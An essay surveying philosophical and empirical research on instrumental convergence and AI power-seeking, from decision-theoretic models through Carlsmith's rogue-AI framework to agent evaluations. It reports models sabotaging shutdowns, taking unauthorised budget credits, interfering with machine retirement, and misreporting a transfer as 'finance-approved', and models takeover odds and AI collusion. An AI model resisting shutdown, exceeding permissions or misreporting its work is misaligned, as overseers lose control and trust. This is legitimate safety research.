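Two positions in a real decision often lead to different outcomes, so neither position's set of lotteries includes the other's. Tarsney therefore also compares the sets after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues did. This makes more pairs of positions comparable but weakens the conclusion.

In Tarsney's counterexample to strict convergence, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and every agent with the reverse preference goes down. The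 second lower lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so the two choices remain equally likely.

Permuted interiority rules out such cases. Under some goals, the best option in the smaller set is only slightly better than the best in its relabelled copy. The larger set surrounds the copy with a margin on every side, so it has an option that is better still under these goals. This makes a randomly drawn goal more likely to favour the larger set than the smaller one.

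Convergence still isn't absolute. Suppose one position offers every lottery in which outcome 1 has a probability of at least 50%, and the other offers only a lottery with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Relabelled, that lottery lies well inside the larger set. But an agent that values only outcome 2 gets 0.6 from it and at most 0.5 from the larger set. (Tarsney's own example uses a choice between two certain outcomes, which is a line segment and so has no interior.)

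The relations also show why Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree. In a grand-world decision, different acts never lead to the same world, so no lottery is available after both. Inclusion and interiority therefore can't hold. Permuted interiority can't hold either, because the lotteries that follow one act all give zero probability to worlds where another act is taken, so they can't vary in that direction. Only permuted inclusion can hold, and it guarantees no more than even odds.

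The effect on actual probabilities can be much smaller. If A stays available later, no goal in a small-world version of the one-or-three example favours fixing A now. In a grand-world version, "A now" and "A later" are different worlds. If each world's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, 1/5 of goals favour fixing A now and 4/5 favour keeping the choice open. Tarsney recognises that an agent might dislike seeking power, which would rule out absolute convergence. But someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it.

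### Is the result trivial?

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and no one concludes from this that superintelligent robots will collect candles.

One of Tarsney's two replies is that the results imply that if a position is better by interiority, every agent with any preferences will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

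Several items on the usual lists of instrumental goals are also special cases. A dead agent has only one lottery left. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive gives it at least as much power, because its options include that lottery. Free information never removes a lottery either, as in Good's theorem. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority if they help with every outcome the agent might want.

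Each case is slightly idealised. People may treat an idle machine differently from a destroyed one, so doing nothing may not have the same results as being destroyed. Tarsney also accepts that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off something that another action would leave open. The candles comparison is therefore too harsh on the theorems but fair as a warning about applying them. The theorems show that an agent would give up something for more power, but not how often it will be offered more power without losing anything else.

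### Why no ranking predicts every choice

Tarsney proves that no one can assign each position a number for its power such that agents with randomly drawn goals always tend towards the position with the higher number. The proof needs only three outcomes.

One position lets the agent remove any one of three outcomes, after which the remaining two are equally likely. The second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. The table gives the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can achieve.

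| Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove one | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it prefers the position that lets it remove an outcome, while an agent that is hard to please mainly wants the one good outcome, so it prefers the position that lets it boost one. Reordering an agent's utilities changes which outcome it removes or boosts, but not which position it prefers. A symmetric distribution can therefore still consist of nearly all one type of agent. No single ranking of the two positions, including a tie, correctly predicts what most agents prefer both when nearly all are easy to please and when nearly all are hard to please.

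Less extreme distributions can also produce opposite majorities. Rescale an agent's utilities so that the worst outcome is worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one m. Removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + m)/2, and boosting the best gives 3/5 + m/5, so removing is better whenever m is above 1/3. If the three utilities are independent uniform draws, m is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and 2/3 of agents prefer to remove. Cubing the utilities before rescaling makes most outcomes rather poor, and the share falls to about 43%. Both distributions meet all of Tarsney's conditions.

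Preventing the worst outcome and securing the best one take different kinds of power, and which kind matters more depends on the agent's goal. Predicting the agent's choice requires some knowledge of where its goals come from.

### Absolute and near-absolute power

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It corresponds to the whole triangle, which includes every other set, so no agent can do better, whatever it wants. The agent with utilities 0, 1 and 1, however, is indifferent between absolute power and removing an outcome.

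Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but expected utility changes only gradually as the set of available lotteries changes, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome it chooses with probability 99%, while the other two outcomes share the remaining 1%. The boosting position lies well inside the set of lotteries this agent can choose from, so every agent with any preferences among the outcomes prefers near-absolute power to that position.

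Neither near-absolute power nor the removing position includes the other, because only removing guarantees that an outcome won't happen. But an agent now prefers to remove only if m is above about 0.99. With uniform utilities, about 99% of agents prefer near-absolute power, and cubing the utilities raises that share. Someone could still construct a distribution in which nearly all agents prefer to remove, but those agents would lose at most 0.005 by having near-absolute power instead, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. This is why Tarsney thinks the missing rankings matter much less for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

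What an agent could lose by seeking power still matters. Suppose that gaining absolute power is worth 1 and that failing to gain it leads to the worst outcome, worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.5 would accept up to a 50% chance of failure, but one whose prospects are already worth 0.95 would accept only 5%. Tarsney expects convergence to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it can mean giving up a quiet private life.

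### What both accept

Gallow and Tarsney both find that random goals tend to favour having more choices later, but neither concludes that an agent will disempower humanity. People could threaten an agent's later choices, but Gallow points out that they also create choices, because an agent dealing with other deliberating agents has more decisions to make. Thorstad uses this to argue that an agent that wants to preserve its options might have reason to keep people around. Tarsney leaves open when one agent's gain in power has to be another's loss.

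Gallow and Tarsney also agree that the argument depends on facts that decision theory can't supply. Gallow asks for empirical work on what desires, if any, AI systems will have. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems' goals will resemble a random draw, and says training might reliably produce agents with little interest in power.

Gallow and Tarsney differ in emphasis partly because they apply different standards. Gallow is testing Bostrom's statement that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, and a slight bias towards some choices can't establish that. Tarsney says that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney thinks the most interesting quantity to calculate would be the chance that such an agent seeks power when it will probably fail and failing would leave it worse off than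 not trying.

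## 2024 to 2026: from what is useful to what is pursued

Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue what would be useful to them. Tarsney's question about bids for power that would probably fail points to a gap in that inference, which several philosophers now reject. They argue that even if power is useful to have, an agent may have to give up too much, risk too much or do too much harm to get it.

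### Billionaires and bank robbers

Gallow separates two theses that Bostrom joined. The convergent instrumental value thesis is that power, technology and resources would be useful to an agent that had them. The instrumental convergence thesis is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. A billion dollars might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow isn't likely to try to make that much, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt could easily fail. An AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has a simpler reason not to gather resources first, because doing so would delay the milk.

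People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire resources. This could mean that resources would be useful to the AI or that the AI will pursue them, and Gallow warns against inferring the second from the first.

Thorstad calls the three claims set out at the start Goal Realization (influence is useful), Goal Pursuit (agents will pursue it) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (they will pursue it to a dangerous degree). Money would help Thorstad too, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. The billionaire example depends on effort and risk, which a more capable agent might reduce, but in the bank example the agent declines even though success is certain.

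Even an agent that pursues power may not seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because ruling the world doesn't appeal to most people, and not just because they expect to fail.

Thorstad (2026) makes the same point about survival in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have several final goals, and something that serves one can damage the rest. Suppose an assistant values finishing a report at 5 and respecting its user's wishes at 8. If the user tells it to shut down, resisting would gain 5 and lose 8. A utility function combines everything an agent values, so theorems that compare whole utility functions already account for such conflicts. But an informal argument about a machine that wants only to win at chess may not apply to one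 that also wants other things.

### Adding a cost and a risk

In the one-or-three example, an agent can choose outcome A now or keep the choice among B, C and D open, and keeping it open is better for three quarters of randomly drawn goals. Suppose instead that keeping it open reduces the agent's utility by c, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the outcomes.

If the best of B, C and D is worth m, the agent keeps the choice when A is worth less than m − c. The probability of that is m − c, or zero if m is below c. Averaging over the possible values of m gives the share of goals that favour keeping the choice:

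∫ from c to 1 of (m − c) × 3m² dm = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

The last term is tiny when c is small, so each increase of 0.01 in c removes about one goal in a hundred. The share is 0.65 when c is 0.1 and 0.55 when c is 0.2. It falls to one half when c is just over 0.25, a quarter of the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes.

Risk works differently. Suppose the agent succeeds in keeping the choice with probability p, and otherwise gets something worth 0. It should try if A is worth less than p × m, and the share of goals for which this is true is

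p × 3/4.

With three outcomes to choose from, the share of goals that favor trying falls below one half once p, the chance of success, is under 2/3. With n outcomes, the share is p × n/(n + 1), which is always less than p, so extra options can't make up for a poor chance of success. An agent with a 40% chance should therefore decline under most goals, even if success would give it a million options.

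Failure can also be worse than any ordinary outcome. If failure is worth −1 and the agent has an even chance of success, no goal favours trying, because even a perfect outcome would only bring the average to zero. With a 90% chance of success, about 57% of goals still favour trying.

In this example, a loss of utility has to be fairly large to make keeping the choice worse for most goals, but a moderate risk of failure is enough. An AI considering whether to defy its developers could easily have less than a two-thirds chance of success. However, these figures are for a randomly chosen goal, and a developer would worry about far smaller shares of goals. At p = 0.1, the attempt still has the higher expected utility for 7.5% of goals.

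### The argument for power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the best-known argument that AI systems will seek power over people. As Thorstad sets it out, the argument predicts that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
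4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports steps 3 and 4. If power helps with most goals, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an AI no reason to want power. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith wrote that a misaligned agent will generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal". That qualification sets aside the drawbacks and risks of gaining power, as well as the agent's other values.

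Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything people would lose. Thorstad doubts that known training failures show misalignment this extreme. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

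Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that such a system would understand what its instructions left unsaid, but weaker evidence about how an AI would act after long training on difficult projects, because an agent can understand an objection and still give it little weight.

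### When seeking power is worth it

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepted that the earlier report had left instrumental convergence too vague. He set out what it would take for an AI to "go rogue", or seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. The AI's plans have to drive its behaviour, and it has to consider rogue plans and carry them out consistently. It also has to care about results far enough ahead that it has time to use the power it gains. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to break into other computers, however much they would help.

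Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, since a good assistant or employee would meet them too. It is less clear that going rogue would be the AI's best option. This depends on the probability of success and on four attitudes:

- **Satisfaction:** how good the AI's best ordinary option is by its own standards.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would gain.
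- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live under a false name abroad. To add some invented numbers, say her job is worth 50 to her, the money and life on the run 100, and getting caught −60. She also dislikes lying and stealing enough to subtract 20 whether or not the theft succeeds. Her expected utility from stealing is

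0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 0,

so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 81%. At 95%, stealing is worth 72, but a pay rise that made her job worth 75 would be enough to keep her honest. So would a stronger dislike of stealing, which subtracted 45 instead of 20.

Carlsmith thinks AI developers should combine control over an AI's options with control over its motives, just as companies rely on both locks and honest staff. Neither kind of control has to be perfect. An employee who moderately dislikes stealing will find a theft unattractive if it would probably fail, even if she would take the money in a company with no locks.

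Some formal results leave out any inhibitions an agent might have about the means it uses. Thorstad discusses a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to continuing to run and 4 to shutting down. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it, and the agent's expected utility is 7. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10% and its expected utility rises to 9.4. Thornley's assumptions, which include that the agent doesn't care about the interference itself, imply that an agent that prefers to keep running will interfere. If the agent disliked tampering enough to lower the utility of interfering by more than 2.4, it would leave the button alone while still preferring to keep running.

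### Easy and hard bids for power

The older arguments often imagined an AI so far ahead that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Carlsmith explains that this makes the incentive much simpler, because failure is so unlikely that the AI's aversion to it hardly matters. Inhibitions matter less too, because an AI with many routes to power can probably find one it doesn't object to. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Whether it takes over then depends mainly on whether it prefers having the power to its best ordinary option.

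Even a very small preference may then be enough to motivate a bid for power. By the earlier calculation for absolute power, an AI whose ordinary work gives it a utility of 0.99 out of a possible 1 would accept at most a 1% chance of failure, but an easy bid may carry less risk than that.

In the one-or-three example, an easy bid brings p close to 1 and c close to 0, so the share of goals for which keeping the choice is better returns to 3/4. If the agent can also choose A later, as an agent with nearly absolute power probably could, keeping the choice is worse for hardly any goals.

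Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if AI progress were very fast, but doesn't think it obvious. Many slightly weaker AIs would exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new system. Inhibitions might also work better than the older arguments assumed. If developers could control an AI's inhibitions, they could make it averse to lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else its overseers would disapprove of, which might block most of the routes.

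A more capable AI should find it easier to gain resources and technology. In conversation, some people have suggested to Gallow that the downsides of doing so would therefore be much smaller for a superintelligence, so it would be more willing to accept them. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides are small is assuming something about what the agent wants.

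Gallow's reply is right about some drawbacks. Greater intelligence won't make a theft more acceptable to an agent that hates stealing. But the probability of success doesn't depend on the agent's desires in the same way, and greater skill should generally raise it. In the one-or-three example, raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 increases the share of goals that favour the attempt from 45% to 71%. Greater capability also reduces the time and materials a project needs, which matter to any agent that could use them for something else. The reply works best against the claim that capability removes every drawback, but there is still good reason to expect more capable agents to attempt more.

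### Rivals and partners

Most of the harm people fear from a power-seeking AI would come from people losing power as the AI gained it. As Tarsney points out, agents that want different things and won't defer to each other limit each other's power. How much an agent gains by taking away someone's power to block outcomes depends on how much their goals conflict.

Suppose an AI can choose among B, C and D, but people can first veto whichever of the three they like least. The AI's goal is again random, and without the veto its choice is worth 3/4 on average.

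| What people want | What they veto | Average value of the AI's choice | What the AI gains by removing the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the AI | The AI's least favourite | 3/4 | Nothing |
| Something unrelated | Any of the three, equally often | 2/3 | 1/12 |
| The exact opposite | The AI's favourite | 1/2 | 1/4 |

An AI whose tastes are merely different from people's has a third as much to gain as one whose tastes are opposed to theirs. On average, a loss of 0.1 would deter the first AI but not the second.

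People can also be useful. Suppose an AI with unrelated tastes can reach a fourth outcome only by working with people. They still veto one outcome, which leaves the AI three to choose from. Its choice is again worth 3/4 on average, the same as if it had removed the people and chosen among B, C and D. If removing them uses any resources or carries any risk, cooperating is better.

This balance changes if the AI learns to reach the fourth outcome without help. Removing the people would then give it all four outcomes without the veto, which is worth 4/5, a gain of 1/20. Cooperation is safest while people provide something the AI can't easily replace.

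*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests giving AIs a credible route to independence off Earth. An AI that expected to leave might cooperate with people because that could be a faster way to build up its abilities. But cooperation would make the AI less dependent on people's infrastructure, which would weaken one of its reasons to cooperate. The proposal would work better if the AI ended up with little use for anything on Earth.

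A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's analysis, expects that if people try to make cooperation an AI's best option, the AI will choose plans that look benign but change conditions in its favour. Only an AI that plans well ahead and that people can't monitor closely could do this, but rewarding cooperation wouldn't be enough to stop such an AI.

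An AI might also cooperate with other AIs against people. Carlsmith points out that AIs with different values would have to share whatever they won. If three of them divided a prize of 100 equally, each would get about 33, so an AI that could get 40 by working with people would do better not to join the other AIs. The AIs could also agree to leave people with a real share of power, and someone who predicts a takeover has to explain why the AIs wouldn't make that deal.

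The risk of a takeover also depends on whether AIs tend to go wrong together. Suppose a takeover needs three AIs, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to join. If the chances are independent, all three are willing one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and always agree, all three are willing one time in ten. Using one AI to guard another therefore gives much less protection if both come from the same training.

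### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether seeking vast resources helps with most goals. On a standard view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. It seems natural to say that an act promotes a goal by making success more likely, but this account needs a baseline for comparison.

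Philosophers have proposed three baselines, and Sharadin uses a job applicant called Artie to show what is wrong with each.

- **Doing nothing.** Suppose Artie will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing would, so this baseline implies that it doesn't promote Artie's goal.
- **Not doing the act.** Writing to the head of department would guarantee the job, but if Artie didn't do that, Artie would write to the dean, which would work equally well. Writing to the head of department then makes no difference to the probability, so it doesn't count either.
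- **The probability just beforehand.** Artie now has the job, and already has a 91% chance of a permanent post because regular publication is likely. Publishing only now and then would give a 75% chance, and never publishing almost none. This baseline implies that occasional publication works against Artie's goal.

Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative, so a claim that sounds alarming can be harmless. For example, a man called Brett would achieve almost any goal better by eating people than by eating poison, but that is no reason to avoid him unless those are his only options.

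Similarly, seeking vast resources serves almost any goal better than seeking none. But an AI will rarely face only those two options, and people could ensure a third by guaranteeing it a moderate amount. It would be worrying if seeking vast resources served almost any goal better than seeking moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks it doesn't. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by getting too rich.

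Some goals are open-ended, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and more resources would always help with those. Sharadin replies that having vast resources isn't the same as pursuing them, because the pursuit is harder and can go wrong in worse ways. Suppose an agent that wants to count the sand on a beach has a 1% chance of finishing with no extra resources, a 90% chance with moderate ones and a 99% chance with vast ones. It can certainly get the moderate amount. If it has an 80% chance of getting the vast amount and otherwise ends up with nothing, trying for the vast amount gives it a chance of

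0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794.

This is far better than seeking nothing but worse than settling for the moderate amount. Seeking vast resources is the best plan only if the chance of getting them exceeds about 91%.

Sharadin's point about comparisons doesn't undermine results like Tarsney's, which already compare one position with another, but it does rule out the common inference that because having something is better than having nothing, having more of it is better than having enough. The gum example is less decisive, because extra money might slightly raise the chance of success, for instance by paying for a taxi to another shop if the first has run out. But as with Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, even a small downside can outweigh such an improvement.

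Sharadin also considers a view on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If an agent's goal is to count every grain, each grain it counts does this, but acquiring a warehouse full of computers doesn't. By this standard, buying paint doesn't promote the goal of having a blue wall either. A definition that excludes so much ordinary preparation is a poor test of whether resources are useful. Its defenders usually combine it with some version of the probability view.

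### Giving up a goal

Bostrom and Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the idea that rationality requires this. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that dropping a goal is not itself a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has.

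A critic of the paper illustrates the argument with a woman called Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. Southan, Ward and Semler would say that she was never means-irrational, because she worked towards the goal while she had it.

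The critic replies that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall, and she knew she would not finish it unless she kept wanting it. Pressing the button was therefore a necessary means to a goal she had at the time, just as buying paint was.

Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this objection. They accept that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures that it will lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails, it no longer wants what it has failed to achieve. The critic answers that the agent can be irrational before it fails. Someone who sets out to cross a desert and knowingly leaves the water behind has already made a mistake, even if they will lose interest in the journey before they get thirsty.

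The critic is right about expected-utility maximisers, because such an agent judges the whole future by the goal it has when it chooses. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or let its goal change to baking cakes after the first day. It would keep its present goal, because that yields 100 paperclips and changing yields only 10. Another agent might score each day by whatever it wanted that day. It would be indifferent to the change if it could bake 10 cakes a day, and would prefer the change if it could bake 20, because one day of paperclips and nine of cakes would score 190 instead of 100.

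In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan explained that the paper claims only that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The paper doesn't assume either way of scoring the future, or predict that AIs will abandon their goals. Southan agreed that keeping a goal can be rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Another commenter argued that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, because people roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible, but said the argument concerns the AIs people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would apply even to a completely alien mind.

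## 2022 to 2026: what language models do in tests and in use

Researchers can't tell from theory what goals trained systems end up with, so they have started testing what the systems do. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, networks trained first to predict text and then to be useful. Developers turn them into agents by giving them tools such as a command line. A model with tools can do some of the things Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about, including gathering resources and interfering with its own shutdown.

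At first, researchers only asked models questions. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write large sets of test questions, which they put to other models. Larger models were more likely to say that they wanted to acquire resources and keep their goals, and training on human feedback made models more likely to say that they wanted to avoid shutdown. But a model that has learned from plenty of science fiction can state such preferences without ever acting on them. Conversely, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* that safety training can teach a model to deny wanting to survive while its decisions still favour its own survival.

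### Interrupted maths problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave language models simple maths problems and arranged for a shutdown to interrupt the work. Some models often sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. This looks a lot like what Omohundro predicted for the chess robot.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a more mundane explanation, that the instructions conflicted. The experimenters had asked the models to solve the problems, which a shutdown would prevent, so a model could have treated the shutdown as another obstacle. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, accept that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the behaviour.

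Other tests have had similar problems. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider it a more direct but narrow test that partly measures what models can do rather than what they tend to do. In another set of experiments, models in fictional companies resorted to extortion, but their behaviour depended partly on whether they judged the situation to be a test. In March 2026, Mia Hopman and colleagues found low rates of scheming in more realistic settings, but the rates were very sensitive to short prompt additions that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative.

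### Four explanations for one action

If an agent disables a control that would have stopped its work, it may have done so as a means to its goal. It may instead have misunderstood unclear instructions, or imitated the many stories in its training text about machines that fight to survive. Or it may have repeated a behavior that was rewarded in training and now appears whether or not it helps.

Seeing the action once isn't enough to choose between these explanations. In the one-or-three example, even an agent that picks its outcome at random usually keeps its options open. Experimenters have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too.

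| Explanation | The behaviour should stop when | It should continue when |
|---|---|---|
| Means to an end | the action no longer helps with the goal | the setting is dull and the instructions are clear |
| Unclear instructions | someone states plainly what comes first | the instructions stay vague, however dull the setting |
| Imitation of stories | the setting no longer resembles a story about AI | the action is useless but suits the plot |
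| Habit left by training | further training removes the habit | the action is useless, or even harms the agent's goal |

The explanations can overlap. A model might get the idea of evading a control from fiction and act on it only when that would be useful. A habit can also depend on circumstances. If training rewarded a model for getting round obstacles, the habit will appear only when there is an obstacle, just as planning would. Habit and planning then lead to different behavior only in unfamiliar situations, where the usual method fails and a new one would work.

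### Seven office tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller et al., May 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to separate these explanations. It uses seven tasks that an AI agent might meet as a remote office worker, each done at a command line with documents, logs and tools. Each task has an official method and a shortcut that the prompt never mentions.

In one task, an agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It is allowed to scale the service back or ask for an extension, but the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, an agent has to finish some analyses before the company retires the machine it is working on, and the shortcut is to keep the machine usable by interfering with the shutdown. The other tasks involve an audit, a queue for computing time, maintenance on a live service,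 a training run that is about to be cut short, and notes that an agent could hide for its future sessions.

Some of these shortcuts, such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, are on the usual lists of convergent instrumental goals. Others are ordinary rule-bending that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included for comparison. A program checks the final state of the files to see whether the agent finished the task and whether it took the shortcut, so the score doesn't depend on how the agent explains itself.

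Each task has eight variants. Ten models attempted every combination of task and variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts can be calculated from the differences and the total they give.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
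| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline with a vague rule instead of a ban | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes and existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1% of the total. These include 18 runs in which the rules allowed it and 14 in which the rules were vague. In the four variants with a clear ban and a working official route, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, about 2%.

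### A useful shortcut and a useless one

The best test for instrumental reasons compares the two variants in which the shortcut is available and permitted. The shortcut helps with the task in only one of them. An agent that took shortcuts out of habit, or because it was playing a rogue AI, should take them about equally often in both variants, while an agent that took them to finish the task should stop when they no longer help.

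The count fell from 17 to 1. If usefulness made no difference, each of the 18 cases would be equally likely to occur in either variant, and the probability of a split at least this lopsided in the expected direction would be less than 1 in 10,000. The true probability is higher because the same few models and tasks produced many of the cases, but the drop is hard to explain unless usefulness played some part.

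The comparison doesn't show that the agents would break rules for the same reason, because neither variant forbids the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues themselves point out that the comparison tests whether the shortcut serves the assigned task, while instrumental convergence is a claim about many different final goals. To test convergence, someone would have to give agents very different goals and see whether they still chose the same means.

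Blocking the official route had the largest effect, adding 15.7 percentage points to the baseline rate. This also fits an agent weighing means to an end. Models finish 98.9% of the tasks when the official route is open, so a shortcut adds little, but when that route is blocked, the shortcut is the only way to finish.

Raising the stakes made no difference, and existential language slightly lowered the rate. If models were acting out stories, higher stakes might have raised it, because a crisis makes a better story than a routine budget problem. An agent that only wants to finish its task gains nothing from the shortcut when the official route works equally well, however important the task is. Higher stakes might matter more when the official route is blocked, but none of the eight variants tests both conditions together.

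Instructions also matter. Replacing the ban with a vague rule raised the count from 4 to 14. In a follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked variant with two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did stating the limit in the prompt or giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. A reminder doesn't make the shortcut less useful, so usefulness can't be all that affects these models. They behave more like Carlsmith's employee, whose dislike of stealing weighs against the money to be gained.

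### Who took the shortcuts

Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. Together they produced 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%). The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. The gap between the Gemini models and the rest was 14.8 points, but with so few models and tasks, the plausible range is about 3 to 28 points. The budget, maintenance and retiring-machine tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases (84.9%).

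This variation matters for Bostrom's thesis, which makes a prediction about agents in general. Ten models faced the same incentives, and two of them did nothing that the scorer counted. When the official route through the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The shortcut was equally useful to both, so the difference must come from how training shaped each model's tradeoff between finishing the task and following the rules.

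Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also used a model to help them read the records of all 86 cases. In 83, they found good evidence that the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. Of these 83, the agent had first tried the official route in 74 and had opened the policy or another document that set the limit in 69. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains few cases, although an agent may have opened a document without understanding it.

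Some agents then misreported what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, and found no sign of coherent planning against the user. The typical agent tried the proper procedure, got stuck and used the nearest workaround.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Models clearly mention a test in only 11 of the 1,680 records, and ten of those come from runs without the shortcut. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so this is weak evidence that models didn't recognise the tests. The tasks also have no real users or lasting consequences, and they are too short to show what an agent would do with weeks to prepare.

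### Swapping the roles

Migliarini and colleagues tested for self-preservation by looking for inconsistency. They told a model either that it was a deployed system facing replacement or that it was the candidate to replace that system. They showed it both systems' scores on standard tests and asked whether to switch. The model saw each of 1,000 scenarios once in each role, with the same scores both times. The candidate's average score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points.

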